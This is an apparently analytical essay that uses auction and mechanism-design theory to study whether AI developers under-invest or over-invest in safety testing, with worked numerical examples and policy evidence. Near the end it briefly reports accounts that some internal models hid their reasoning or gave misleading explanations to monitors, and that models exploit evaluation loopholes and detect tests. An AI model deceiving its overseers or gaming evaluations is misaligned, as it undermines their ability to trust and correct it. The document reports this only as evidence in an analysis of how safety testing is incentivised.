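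Bergemann and colleagues also consider values with two parts, one shared by all bidders and one specific to each. If bidders can investigate the parts separately, they investigate the specific part the right amount and the shared part too much. The developers in the example would therefore study their own modifications the right amount and the open-weight model too much. Learning about the open-weight model helps a developer avoid paying too much for the slot, but it doesn't help to decide which product needs the slot most, because a flaw in the model raises the value of testing every product by the same amount. However, the setup leaves out the benefit of sharing findings. A developer that tells the others about a flaw in the open-weight model may save them a great deal of harm, and this benefit could be much larger than the effort wasted on studying it too much.

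### The baseline with linked values

With private values, three of the five developers investigated, as a planner would want. With α at 0.5, three still investigate, because the gain θᵢ − y does not depend on α. But the social gains from the first four investigations fall by half, to 0.0625, 0.0417, 0.0286 and 0.0203. Only the first exceeds the cost of 0.05, so a planner would now stop after one.

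If the slot goes to a random developer without any investigation, it is worth 1.5 on average, since the winner's own type contributes 0.5 and the other four types contribute 0.25 each. One investigation raises this to 1.5625, a net gain of 0.0125 after costs. Three investigations raise it to 1.6328 but cost 0.15, which is a net loss of 0.0172 compared with random allocation.

The evaluator bears this loss, as its average fee drops from 1.5 to about 1.46. Each of the three developers still expects a small gain after paying for its investigation. With private values, the fee rose when developers investigated. An evaluator that depends on fees would therefore have its own reason to discourage investigation of linked models, though a government institute should care about the total.

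| α | Developers that investigate | Number a planner would choose | Net gain from the developers' choice | Net gain from the planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2 | 0.049 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | −0.017 | 0.013 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | −0.084 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | −0.150 | 0 |

A weak link does no harm in this example. Up to an α of about 0.13, the planner also wants three investigations, because the third is still worth more than its cost. Above about 0.44, three investigations are worse than none, and above 0.6 the planner wants none at all.

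Bergemann and colleagues prove that the gap between private and social gains from investigating widens as α rises and narrows as more developers investigate. At α = 0.5, the first investigation is worth 0.0625 more to the developer than to society, and the fourth only 0.0203 more. At a cost of 0.1, for example, this excess incentive would lead one developer to investigate when a planner would want none, for a net loss of 0.0375.

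Very cheap or very expensive investigations cause no waste. At a cost of 0.01, all five developers would investigate, and above 0.125 none would; the planner would make the same choice in both cases. Waste occurs between these extremes, and falling costs can move an industry into or out of that range. According to Li, oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico used three-dimensional seismic surveys for 5 per cent of wells in 1989 and 80 per cent by 1996, as the surveys became cheaper. This shows how strongly such spending can respond to price, but not whether the surveys were worth their cost to society.

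If developers cannot coordinate on which three should investigate, the result is somewhat worse. In the equilibrium where all five act alike, each investigates with probability of about 0.64, the same as with private values. A planner who had to choose one probability for everyone would choose about 0.16. The developers' probability leads to an average net loss of 0.028, compared with a gain of 0.005 under the planner's.

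### Why another efficient auction would not help

When types are independent, an evaluator cannot reduce the reward for investigation by switching to a different auction that still gives the slot to the right model. The argument depends only on developers' incentives to report truthfully.

Let q(θ) be the chance that a developer with type θ wins the slot under some mechanism, and let U(θ) be its expected payoff, leaving aside the cost of investigating. Now take a developer whose type is slightly higher, θ + d. It could report θ. It would then have the same chance of winning and the same expected payment as a developer whose type really is θ, but the slot would be worth d more to it. Truthful reporting must pay at least as well as this lie, so U(θ + d) is at least U(θ) + d × q(θ). A developer of type θ could likewise claim to be θ + d, and ruling out that lie means that U(θ + d) is at most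 U(θ) + d × q(θ + d). As d shrinks the two limits meet, so the payoff rises with the type at the rate q(θ). Adding up these increases gives

U(θ) = U(0) + ∫₀^θ q(t) dt.

An ex post efficient mechanism must give the slot to the developer with the highest type, which fixes q. The designer can choose only the constant U(0), for instance by charging everyone a fee or paying everyone a subsidy. A developer that has not investigated can report 0.5 and receive U(0.5), so its gain from investigating is the average of U(θ) − U(0.5), where U(0) cancels out.

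*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1999) proves a more general version, in which any two mechanisms with the same allocation give participants the same expected payments, up to a constant. Bergemann and colleagues apply this result to their own model and find that an ordinary ascending auction that allocates the object efficiently gives bidders the same expected payoffs as the generalized VCG mechanism, and therefore the same excessive incentive to investigate.

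The evaluator therefore has to change q itself to make investigation less profitable, which means sometimes giving the slot to a model for which it is worth less. Li describes this as a conflict between giving developers ex ante efficient incentives to acquire information and using that information efficiently ex post. Under private values, the same mechanism did both.

The evaluator does not always need to change the rule because of this conflict. In Li's model, where bidders choose how accurate their information is, the ex post efficient mechanism remains the best available if the link between values is weak or there are many bidders. A weak link means that private and social incentives differ little. When there are many bidders, competition already keeps the reward for investigating low, so there is no need to lower it further by misallocating the object. Few developers compete at the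 frontier of AI, so only the weak-link condition seems likely to apply to them.

The impossibility result also requires developers' types to be independent. If their findings are correlated, an evaluator can check one developer's report against another's and base payments on the comparison. The sign of α affects only the direction of the distortion. If α were negative, developers would investigate too little.

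### Findings that do not fit into one number

So far, we have treated each developer's knowledge as a single number, but a real investigation would produce more than that. A company that red-teams a product built on the shared model might learn separately how risky its own modifications are and how risky the underlying model is. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) show that efficient mechanisms then exist only in exceptional cases, even if the information is free.

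Suppose the slot's worth to A is the risk in A's own modifications, plus the risk that A finds in the shared model, plus half of the risk that B finds in the shared model. The slot's worth to B follows the same formula with the roles exchanged. B has found a risk of 0.55 in its own modifications and 0.2 in the shared model. A's findings may be either of the following:

| Risk in A's modifications | Risk A finds in the shared model | Slot's worth to A | Slot's worth to B |
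|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 1.05 |

The slot should go to A if most of the risk lies in A's own modifications, and to B if most of it lies in the shared model. But A cares only about the total, which is 0.8 in both cases. Any report has the same consequences for A in either case, so the evaluator cannot give A a reason to reveal which one is true. The evaluator could set a price that leaves A indifferent between winning and losing, and hope that A then tells the truth, but for any given report from B this would work for only one total. If A's findings added up to slightly more or less than 0.8, A would prefer one outcome and report whatever brought it about.

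Maskin first observed this difficulty in 1992, and Jehiel and Moldovanu show that it persists even when the link between bidders is extremely weak. A weak link does limit the damage, since the slot can go to the wrong developer only when it is worth nearly the same to both. Dasgupta and Maskin also find that, in a broad class of cases, their auction does as well as any mechanism can, given bidders' incentives. In the example, such a mechanism would treat every A with a total of 0.8 alike and give the slot to the developer that valued it more on average.

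Allocation is harder when the evaluator has different kinds of slots. Suppose the evaluator has one cyber slot and one biology slot, and must give one to A and the other to B. A finding about cyber risk counts in full towards a developer's own value for the cyber slot and at half weight towards the other developer's. Biological risks depend more on the individual product, so a finding about them counts at only a tenth towards the other developer's value for the biology slot. B has found a risk of 0.6 in each area.

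If A has found a risk of 0.8 in both areas, it should get the biology slot, because the total value is then 1.86, compared with 1.78 if it gets the cyber slot. If A has found 0.4 in both, it should get the cyber slot, because the total is then 1.34 rather than 1.26. In both cases, however, the cyber slot is worth 0.24 more to A than the biology slot. Because A is sure to get one of the slots, only this difference affects its report, so the evaluator cannot tell the two cases apart.

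The example fails because it violates Jehiel and Moldovanu's general condition. Suppose a unit of a developer's information about one allocation matters twice as much to that developer as a unit about another. An efficient mechanism can exist only if it also matters exactly twice as much to all the developers taken together. This always holds with private values, since the information affects nobody else, and it holds in some perfectly symmetric cases. Otherwise, the slightest change in the weights breaks the equality. With single-number types, by contrast, the information only has to rank the allocations in the same order for the developer as for the group, so many different weights are possible.

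Ciupan constructs an efficient auction for a restricted class of cases with several kinds of information, in which values are linear and each buyer benefits from only one good. In Ciupan's illustration, two collectors compete for two paintings, and each gives the other's estimate the same weight for both paintings. An evaluator might be able to do something similar if cyber and biological findings carried over between products to the same extent. If both counted at half weight in the example above, the evaluator would need to learn nothing from A except its preference between the slots.

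## Why developers may investigate too little

In the linear model, the generalized VCG mechanism leads developers to investigate too much, if it distorts their choices at all, even when several products share a flaw. This holds as long as α is between 0 and 1. Shared risk is therefore not enough to explain why developers would investigate too little. They might do so because a dangerous rival makes their own tests less valuable, because a test protects people outside the industry, or because a finding is useful only to someone else. They might also wait for one another to investigate, or prefer not to know what a test would find.

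### When one model's danger makes another matter less

Suppose two developers are each about to release a chatbot that might guide a novice through growing a pathogen. If the first chatbot can certainly do this, people who want such help need the second one less, and fewer of them will try to misuse it. Testing the second chatbot is therefore worth less to its developer, and α is negative in this case.

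In the earlier example, developer A has a type of 0.8 and B has a type of 0.6. If α is −0.5, the slot is worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 to A and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to B. A pays what the slot would be worth to it if its type were 0.6, which is 0.3, so it gains 0.2. This is less than the 0.3 of value added by giving the slot to A instead of B. A pays more than B loses because B's loss shrinks as A's type rises, while the price cannot, since A would then exaggerate its type to pay less.

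Society's gain from a finding that moves the slot is still (1 − α) times the developer's gain, but 1 − α is now greater than 1. Bergemann and colleagues note that each further investigation still adds less than the one before, so developers stop at or before the point where a planner would.

In the baseline with five developers, the loss from too little investigation is small. At α = −0.25, a planner would want four investigations instead of three, but the fourth adds 0.0508 at a cost of 0.05, so skipping it loses less than 0.001. If α is below −0.25, the slot can have a negative value even for the developer with the highest type, and the evaluator might do better to leave it unused. The loss from too little investigation is larger when investigations are expensive. If each cost 0.13, no developer would investigate, since the first would gain only 0.125. That investigation would be worth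 0.156 to society, so skipping it would lose a net 0.026.

The chatbots only illustrate how α could be negative. The links between AI products described earlier all push it in the other direction.

### Harm to people outside the industry

Third-party harm is a more convincing reason to expect too little investigation. Suppose that developers have private values, and that a test of developer i's model is worth θᵢ to the developer and also spares outsiders a loss of hθᵢ. If i's finding moves the slot away from a rival with type y, the developer gains θᵢ − y as before. Society gains

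(θᵢ − y) + h(θᵢ − y) = (1 + h)(θᵢ − y).

If h is 1, outsiders benefit from each investigation as much as the developer that pays for it does, so the investigation is worth twice as much to society as to the developer.

| Investigation | Gain to the developer | Gain to society if α = −0.25 and h = 0 | Gain to society if α = 0 and h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.250 |
| Second | 0.0833 | 0.104 | 0.167 |
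| Third | 0.0573 | 0.0716 | 0.115 |
| Fourth | 0.0406 | 0.0508 | 0.0813 |
| Fifth | 0.0271 | 0.0339 | 0.0542 |

When h is 1, every investigation is worth more to society than its cost of 0.05, so all five developers should investigate, but only three do, as before.

Developers carry out the three most valuable of the five investigations by themselves. Compared with no investigation, these three raise total value by 0.381 after costs, while all five would raise it by 0.417. As h grows, the share of the possible gain that developers achieve by themselves falls from 91 per cent towards 80 per cent. The missing fifth may still be a large loss. If a test protected outsiders a hundred times as much as it protected the developer, society would lose about 6.7 without the other two investigations, while no slot is worth more than 1 to any developer.

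Costly investigations again make things worse. At a cost of 0.13, no developer would investigate, even though a planner would want two investigations. With h at 1, society would lose 0.157.

Only the part of the outside harm that varies with a developer's type affects these gains. If testing any of the five models would spare the public the same amount of harm, the public would gain nothing from better information about which one to test. The example also assumes that the developer with the most to gain from a test has the model that most endangers the public. If that is false, the auction may give the slot to the wrong developer, and better information about developers' own gains would not change that.

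If values are also positively linked, the two distortions work against each other. Society's gain from moving the slot is then (1 − α + h)(θᵢ − y), so developers have the right incentive to investigate when h = α, too little when h > α, and too much when h < α. For example, with α = 0.5 and h = 1, a planner would want four investigations, but developers would still carry out three.

This calculation assumes that the harm to outsiders depends only on the tested developer's own type. But a flaw in a shared model might raise that harm as much as it raises the slot's value to the developer. The factor would then be (1 + h)(1 − α), which equals 1 when α is 0.5 and h is 1, so three investigations would be the right number. For risks that fall mostly on the public, developers still seem more likely to investigate too little than too much. If outsiders bore nine times as much harm as the developer,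 developers would investigate too much only if α exceeded 0.9.

### Findings that only help to choose between others

In the linear model, one developer's finding never changes which of two others should get the slot, because it raises the slot's worth to both by the same amount. Bergemann and colleagues call this the no-crossing property. They prove that if it holds and values are positively linked, developers gain more from investigating than society does, even when values are not linear. Without the property, developers can gain less than society does.

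Suppose developers A, B and C are competing for an evaluation slot, and only A sells a coding agent. C has an idea for a new attack on coding agents but has not checked whether it works. The attack is equally likely to work or fail. The slot is worth 0.9 to A if the attack works and 0.1 if it doesn't. It is worth 0.6 to B and 0.2 to C in either case.

If C does not investigate, the slot should go to B, because it is worth 0.6 to B and only 0.5 to A on average. If C does investigate, the slot goes to A half the time and to B the other half, and its average worth rises to 0.75. C's investigation therefore adds 0.15, three times its cost in the baseline. But C never wins the slot, and the VCG mechanism neither charges nor pays the losers. C gains nothing from investigating, so it will not spend anything on it.

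C's finding matters more to A than to C, so the example also violates the single-crossing condition. The violation is harmless here because C cannot win the slot whatever it reports, so it has no reason to lie. A could pay C to test the attack, but only if A knew that C had the idea.

Bergemann and colleagues show that the no-crossing property can fail even when single crossing holds. In their example, the slot is worth

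vᵢ = (1 + θᵢ)² + (θⱼ + θₖ)θⱼθₖ

to developer i, where j and k are the other two developers and all types are uniform between 0 and 1. They leave out the calculations, but a single case is enough to show the failure. If A has found a type of 0.52 and C has not investigated, the slot should go to C when B's type is below about 0.42, and to A when B's type is between 0.42 and 0.52. B's finding decides the matter, and B gets the slot in neither case. The stakes are very small, though. Choosing wrongly between A and C costs at most 0.023 when the slot is worth about 2.3, or roughly 1 per cent.

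How much this matters for AI depends on how evenly findings transfer across products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that risks in one foundation model (a general model on which others build products) often transfer to other models. The no-crossing property holds if an attack transfers equally well to every competing product. If it works on only some of them, the team that discovers it may have the least to gain from checking.

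### Findings that are useless on their own

In the baseline, one developer's investigation makes the next one less worthwhile, but in other cases it can make the next one more worthwhile. In another example from Bergemann and colleagues, two developers have types drawn uniformly from −5 to 1, α is 0.5, and each investigation costs 0.01. A negative type could represent a test that takes more staff time, or delays a release longer, than its results are worth. The evaluator may leave the slot unused.

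If neither developer investigates, each type is −2 on average and the slot is worth −3 to either of them, so it stays unused. If only A investigates, the best it can find is a type of 1, which makes the slot worth 1 − 1 = 0, so no finding by A alone can justify using it. If both investigate, the evaluator uses the slot one time in twelve, and it is then worth 0.5 on average. Together, the two investigations create an expected value of 0.0417 at a cost of 0.02, so a planner would want both.

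Under the generalized VCG mechanism, each developer gains 0.0139 on average when both investigate, which also exceeds the cost of 0.01. Both investigating is therefore an equilibrium. Neither investigating is also an equilibrium, because a developer that investigates alone spends 0.01 and gains nothing. A cautious developer could easily end up in the second equilibrium, because investigating is worthwhile only if it believes the other is at least 72 per cent likely to investigate.

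Bergemann and colleagues remark that the private gain in this example is at least as high as the social gain. This is true when the other developer has not investigated, since both gains are zero, but false when it has. If A has investigated, B's investigation raises the slot's expected value from 0 to 0.0417, and B receives only a third of that increase, or 0.0139. A receives another third, and the evaluator collects the rest in fees.

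B gets so little because its finding often shows that the slot should go to A. Suppose A has found a type of 0.6. While B's type is unknown, the slot is worth 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 to A, so the evaluator leaves it unused. If B finds a type of 0.4, the slot becomes worth 0.8 to A. A wins it, pays 0.6 and keeps 0.2, while B receives none of the 0.8 it created. The no-crossing property also fails here because B's finding determines whether the slot goes to A or to nobody.

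At a cost of 0.01, the evaluator could solve the coordination problem by announcing who should investigate, as in the baseline. At a cost of 0.015, the announcement would not work, because each developer would lose money by investigating even if it were certain that the other would too. Yet the two investigations would still be worth more than they cost.

The example also works without negative types. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a third developer with a known positive value could replace the unused slot. Two developers would then have to investigate before either could show that its model needed the test more.

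### Reasons to prefer not knowing

Beyond what a developer spends on an investigation, the findings themselves can be expensive, because a company that learns its model is dangerous may have to postpone the release. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that OpenAI has said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

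In the baseline, the third developer gains only 0.0073 from investigating after costs. If it expects a 10 per cent chance of a finding that would force a delay costing it 0.1, the expected cost of 0.01 is enough to stop it from investigating. An expected cost of 0.04 would leave only one developer investigating, and 0.08 would leave none. If the delay costs society less than it costs the company, for example because customers switch to a safer rival product, part of the lost investigation is also a loss to society. When nobody investigates, that loss can reach 0.116, the whole net gain in the baseline.

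Developers may also avoid investigating risks because the findings could be used against them in court. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers in safety-critical fields have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger unless the law requires them to keep records and outsiders examine them. It cites *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* as a precedent for companies losing cases after discussing risks in documents that a court could obtain. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes companies hiding the results of forensic investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It says there is evidence of this in cyber insurance and no reason why AI should be different.

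*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), by contrast, concludes from case studies of nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that transparency reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. The two views are compatible because a record of a risk helps a company that can show it dealt with the risk, but hurts one that released the product anyway. Ignorance is therefore most attractive to a developer that expects to release its model whatever it finds, which is also the developer whose findings the evaluator most needs. Developers have reason to consider the legal danger, since Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that by November 2026 AI companies faced lawsuits over loss of control of their systems.

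A duty to disclose findings can discourage investigation even without lawsuits. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to learn how much harm their products are likely to do. Because customers cannot tell whether a silent company knows nothing or is hiding something, companies publish good news and withhold bad news when disclosure is voluntary. Mandatory disclosure makes them publish both, so information is worth less to them and fewer acquire it.

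For example, suppose customers' valuations of a product are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the product costs nothing to make, and the expected harm to each customer is either 0 or 0.4, with equal probability. If the company charges the most profitable price in each case, it earns 0.25 when customers know the harm is 0, 0.09 when they know it is 0.4, and 0.16 when they expect the average of 0.2.

With mandatory disclosure, a company that investigates earns (0.25 + 0.09)/2 = 0.17 on average. It earns 0.16 without investigating, so it will pay at most 0.01 to find out. With voluntary disclosure, it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. If customers assume that a silent company has not investigated, investigating raises its average earnings to (0.25 + 0.16)/2 = 0.205, a gain of 0.045. If customers assume that a silent company is hiding a bad result, a company that has not investigated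 earns only 0.09, and investigating raises its average earnings by 0.08, to 0.17.

Suppose an investigation costs 0.012. Under mandatory disclosure, no company investigates, and the total benefit to a company and its customers is 0.240. Under voluntary disclosure, every company investigates, and customers correctly infer bad results when a company discloses nothing. The total is then 0.243 after subtracting the cost of investigating. If an investigation cost 0.03, companies would still investigate under voluntary disclosure, but the total would be only 0.225 because the investigation would cost more than the information is worth. Mandatory disclosure would then be better. Polinsky and Shavell also find that either rule can be better, depending on the circumstances.

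The earlier paper *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) reached a starker result for tests that cost nothing. If disclosure is voluntary, a seller will test and disclose the results, because customers would otherwise treat the untested product as a bad one. The seller might not test if disclosure is mandatory.

Both results depend on customers who notice when a company discloses nothing and whose own safety is at stake. When the harm falls on third parties, customers have less reason to care, and voluntary disclosure puts less pressure on the company to investigate. The models apply quite directly to an evaluator that passes developers' reports to a regulator or publishes them. Asking for a report is then a form of mandatory disclosure, and a developer can honestly answer that it does not know.

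Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would do no damage if the government could order the right amount of investigation. In practice, regulators can specify only part of the investigation needed. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a rider of 150 pounds but not with a heavier one. Similarly, an AI developer could run every required benchmark and avoid the open-ended red-teaming that might turn up something new.

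### Waiting for someone else to look

Polinsky and Shavell assume that each company makes a different product, because otherwise one company's disclosure would affect the others. That assumption doesn't hold for developers that share a model. If one of them finds and reports a flaw, the rest can repair their own products without paying for the search.

Suppose that finding a flaw costs 0.05 and that early warning of it is worth 0.03 to each of five developers. The finding is worth 0.15 in total, but no single developer gains enough to look for it. Now suppose that the warning is worth 0.08 to each. Every developer would rather search than leave the flaw undiscovered, but would prefer someone else to do the searching. If they cannot agree on who should do it and all behave alike, each searches with a probability p at which it is indifferent between searching and waiting:

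0.08 × (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05.

The solution is a p of about 0.11, which gives a 56 per cent probability that nobody searches, even though a single search would benefit the group by 0.40. With only two developers, that probability would be 39 per cent. Adding developers makes it less likely that anyone searches, because each has more rivals to rely on.

The earlier conclusion that developers study a shared model too much therefore holds only if findings stay private and are useful only for bidding. Keeping findings private would prevent free-riding, but every developer would then have to pay to find the same flaw, and some would release products without finding it.

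*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting system that takes free-riding into account. Developers would report evaluation results, incidents and dangerous capabilities to the government, independent experts and one another, but a developer would receive such information only if it contributed its own. Developers would share commercially sensitive details about how they trained their models only with the government.

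This rule of reciprocity encourages developers to join but may not encourage them to search for risks. A developer could report the results of a few cheap tests and receive the results of its rivals' expensive ones. To prevent this, the system's operators would have to judge how much each contribution was worth, which is difficult when a thorough search that finds nothing looks much like no search.

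### What is known about developers' own testing

Outsiders cannot observe most of a developer's investigation, so the evidence is largely what companies publish and what their employees say. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine models had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

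These figures measure disclosure, and the companies may have run tests privately, as SemiAnalysis acknowledged. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company free to stay silent will not publish bad results. The count also includes many years of releases, most of which were probably too weak to need tests for catastrophic risks. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, although the largest ones publish safety reports for some of their major models.

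In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts grades nine developers. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. According to Bug's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, an earlier edition of the index found that only the top three companies reported any testing for high-risk capabilities such as help with biological or cyber terrorism, and that even their tests often lacked a clear rationale or rigorous standards. The grades, too, partly reflect how open a company is. But they suggest that any shortfall is much larger at some companies than at others, which fits poorly with the baseline's assumption that developers are identical.

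Most developers are free to decide how much to test. According to the International AI Safety Report, which the blog barnoldlaw (2026) reproduces in part, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management is voluntary. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest companies have since weakened important safety commitments. Weaker commitments remove one reason to keep testing when the private gain is small, though they do not prove that a company has cut its testing.

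The same international report warns that reliable testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In the baseline model, this corresponds to a higher c. If c rose from 0.05 to 0.06, the number of developers that investigate would fall from three to two. A planner would make the same reduction with private values and no harm to outsiders, but would still want four developers to investigate with h at 1.

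Other evidence shows that leading developers do look for risks in their models and find them. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that AI's power was outgrowing human control dangerously fast. According to IBTimes UK's summary of their accounts, some internal models concealed how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. The companies would not have known this if they had chosen not to look. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, still resigned and wrote that AI companies were not "being nearly careful enough" (quoted in thezvi, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*).

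Robinson's complaint is about care in general. It could refer to too little investigation or to too little action on what investigations find, which call for different remedies. To show that a company investigates too little, an outsider would need to know roughly what another month of red-teaming would cost and how often it would change a decision about a model. Published test results and safety grades include neither number, so the claim that developers investigate too little still rests mainly on the argument about third-party harm.

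## Payments and rules that repair the incentive to investigate

The efficient auction makes developers investigate too much when a shared flaw links the values of their slots, and too little when most of the harm falls on the public. An evaluator that wants less investigation can make the auction's result depend less on what developers report. To get more investigation, it usually has to change what developers pay or find a way to see what investigation they have done.

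### Treating similar reports alike

Suppose the evaluator accepts only two bids, high and low, and draws lots when several developers make the same bid. A developer with a type of 0.9 then wins no more often than one with a type of 0.6, so a developer gains less from finding out which type it has. As we saw, a developer's payoff rises with its type at a rate equal to its chance of winning. The reward for investigating therefore depends on how steeply that chance rises with type, and pooling nearby reports makes it rise less steeply.

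Li finds that when values are positively linked and the evaluator treats all bidders alike, it is best to pool reports wherever a little more spending would spread bidders' estimates apart fastest. If extra spending spreads them at the same rate everywhere, an ordinary auction with a few permitted bids is enough. eBay and the American spectrum auctions require minimum bid increments, mainly for speed and simplicity, and Li suggests they may also discourage wasteful investigation.

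Li proves that sometimes leaving the slot unused is never the best way to weaken the incentive to investigate. The evaluator can instead give the slot away at random, which discourages investigation just as well and puts the slot to use. If this mostly benefited high types, the probability of winning would again rise more steeply with type, so Li's proof raises the lowest types' chances.

The gains can be small. In Li's worked example, two bidders have values linked with α = 7/8. Each can pay to raise the accuracy of its findings, meaning the probability that a finding reflects its true type rather than noise, above a baseline of 0.5. Both bidders raise it to 0.611 in a normal second-price auction, but only to 0.583 if the auction allows only two bid amounts. By the example's formulas, the two-bid auction raises the object's expected value net of investigation costs from 0.9410 to 0.9414.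 A planner who could dictate the accuracy would choose 0.514 and reach 0.9481, so the two-bid auction recovers about 6 per cent of the loss. The lottery that discourages investigation also sends the object to the wrong bidder more often.

With costs of this form, the plain auction is already the best symmetric rule if α is at most 0.5. At α = 7/8, it becomes the best when there are six or more bidders.

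In the baseline with five developers, where each learns its type exactly or not at all, a coarse rule helps sooner. At α = 0.5, three developers investigate under the efficient auction, for a net loss of 0.0172 compared with random allocation. The evaluator could avoid that loss simply by holding a lottery. (A lottery is less attractive in Li's example because it would throw away the information that bidders have for free.)

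Limiting who may bid would be even better. Suppose the evaluator lets only developer A bid for the slot, at a price equal to what the slot would be worth to A if A's type were 0.5. If A declines, the evaluator gives the slot free to one of the other four, chosen at random. A gains 0.125 on average from investigating, so it pays the 0.05 cost of doing so. The others have no reason to investigate because their reports don't affect who gets the slot. This produces the single investigation that a planner would choose and a net gain of 0.0125. At α = 0.25, the evaluator could let two developers bid.

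This rule works well only if the excluded developers know nothing. If they investigate anyway, for instance to repair their models, the evaluator ignores useful findings. Li also argues that unequal treatment can help, since encouraging one bidder to investigate discourages the rest. The argument is sound, but its numerical example in the 2017 version can't be right. With private values, the example gives an average net value of 0.71, when even free and perfect information would yield only 0.67.

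Coarse rules do little to correct underinvestigation. In Li's model, giving the slot to the highest type already makes the chance of winning rise as steeply as possible with type, so any other rule weakens the incentive to investigate. The baseline is an exception. If the evaluator treats all types above 0.5 alike, a fairly risky model wins as often as a very dangerous one, and the value of the fourth investigation to the developer rises from 0.041 to 0.059, enough to cover its cost. But the evaluator then ignores most of what the four developers have found, and the slot's average value is 0.73, compared with 0.77 when three investigate under the efficient auction. Mixing the two rules just enough to keep the fourth developer investigating would raise the average value above 0.77 by only 0.003, which would justify the cost of a fourth investigation only if the public suffered more than fifteen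 times as much harm as the developer.

### Comparing reports on a shared flaw

So far, developers' types have been independent, because each team attacked the shared model in its own way. If two teams look for the same flaw, each team's result helps predict the other's, so the evaluator can base payments on how the results compare. Crémer and McLean showed in 1988 that when bidders' information is correlated, a seller can use such payments to allocate efficiently and collect the bidders' entire surplus. Their result assumes that bidders get this information for free. Bikhchandani and Obara (2011), in *Mechanism Design with Information Acquisition*, point out that it can fail when information is costly, and look for payments that still work when bidders investigate covertly.

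In the main construction, a developer's expected payment equals its effect on everyone else, whatever the state of the world. The evaluator can't observe the state but can estimate it from the other developers' reports.

Suppose A and B built their products on the same model, which has a flaw that is equally likely to be serious or minor. B has many more users. If the flaw is serious, the slot is worth 1.0 to B and 0.6 to A. If it is minor, the slot is worth 0.1 to B and 0.3 to A. A can find out which it is at a cost of 0.05. B already has test results that are right 80 per cent of the time. The evaluator uses A's report to decide who gets the slot and B's report only to set A's payment.

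| A's report | B's report | Who gets the slot | Payment to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Serious | B | 1.3 |
| Serious | Minor | B | −0.2 |
| Minor | Either | A | 0 |

If the flaw is serious and A reports this, A receives 0.8 × 1.3 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.0 on average, which is what the slot is worth to B. A prefers this to keeping the slot, which is worth 0.6 to A. If the flaw is minor and A claims it is serious, A receives 0.2 × 1.3 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.1 on average, which is also what the slot is then worth to B. A prefers to keep the slot, which is worth 0.3 to A. With independent types, the small company could win the slot in this kind of case only by playing the flaw down.

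The payments also give A the right reason to investigate. Without investigating, A does best by always reporting a serious flaw, which earns it 0.55 on average. If it investigates and tells the truth, it earns 0.65. The slot's average value also rises from 0.55 to 0.65, so A's gain equals society's. B has no reason to lie, since its report affects only A's payment. If B's results had cost it money, it would need a payment of its own that depended on A's report.

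Bikhchandani and Obara show that payments like these almost always exist if the other developers can make at least as many combinations of reports as there are possible states. With two states, one other developer with two possible reports is enough. They also give a method that can work with fewer reports, in which each developer chooses among bets on what the others will report. The evaluator designs the bets so that a developer with the recommended amount of information picks the right one and wouldn't change its choice if it learned more. It then raises the stakes until they outweigh anything the developer could gain from the slot. The method can correct too little investigation, because a developer that skips it will often pick the wrong bet, and too much, because a developer that investigates further spends money without improving its choice.

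The payments become very large when the reports are only weakly correlated. If B's results were right 55 per cent of the time, the evaluator would have to pay A 5.05 when both reports said the flaw was serious, and charge A 3.95 when B disagreed. The slot itself is never worth more than 1.0. Bikhchandani and Obara assume that participants have enough money for any payment, but one unlucky disagreement could bankrupt a start-up.

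The evaluator also needs to know how accurate each developer's results are. Suppose it uses the payments in the table, but B is right only 60 per cent of the time. When the flaw is minor, A can expect 0.4 × 1.3 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40 from calling it serious, which is more than the 0.3 it would get from keeping the slot. A will therefore report a serious flaw whatever it knows, and will not investigate. For a new kind of red-teaming, nobody is likely to know whether the results are right 60 or 80 per cent of the time.

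Collusion is another weakness. If the flaw is minor but both developers report that it's serious, B gets a slot worth 0.1 and A receives 1.3, for a total of 1.4 instead of the 0.3 they would have gotten by reporting honestly.

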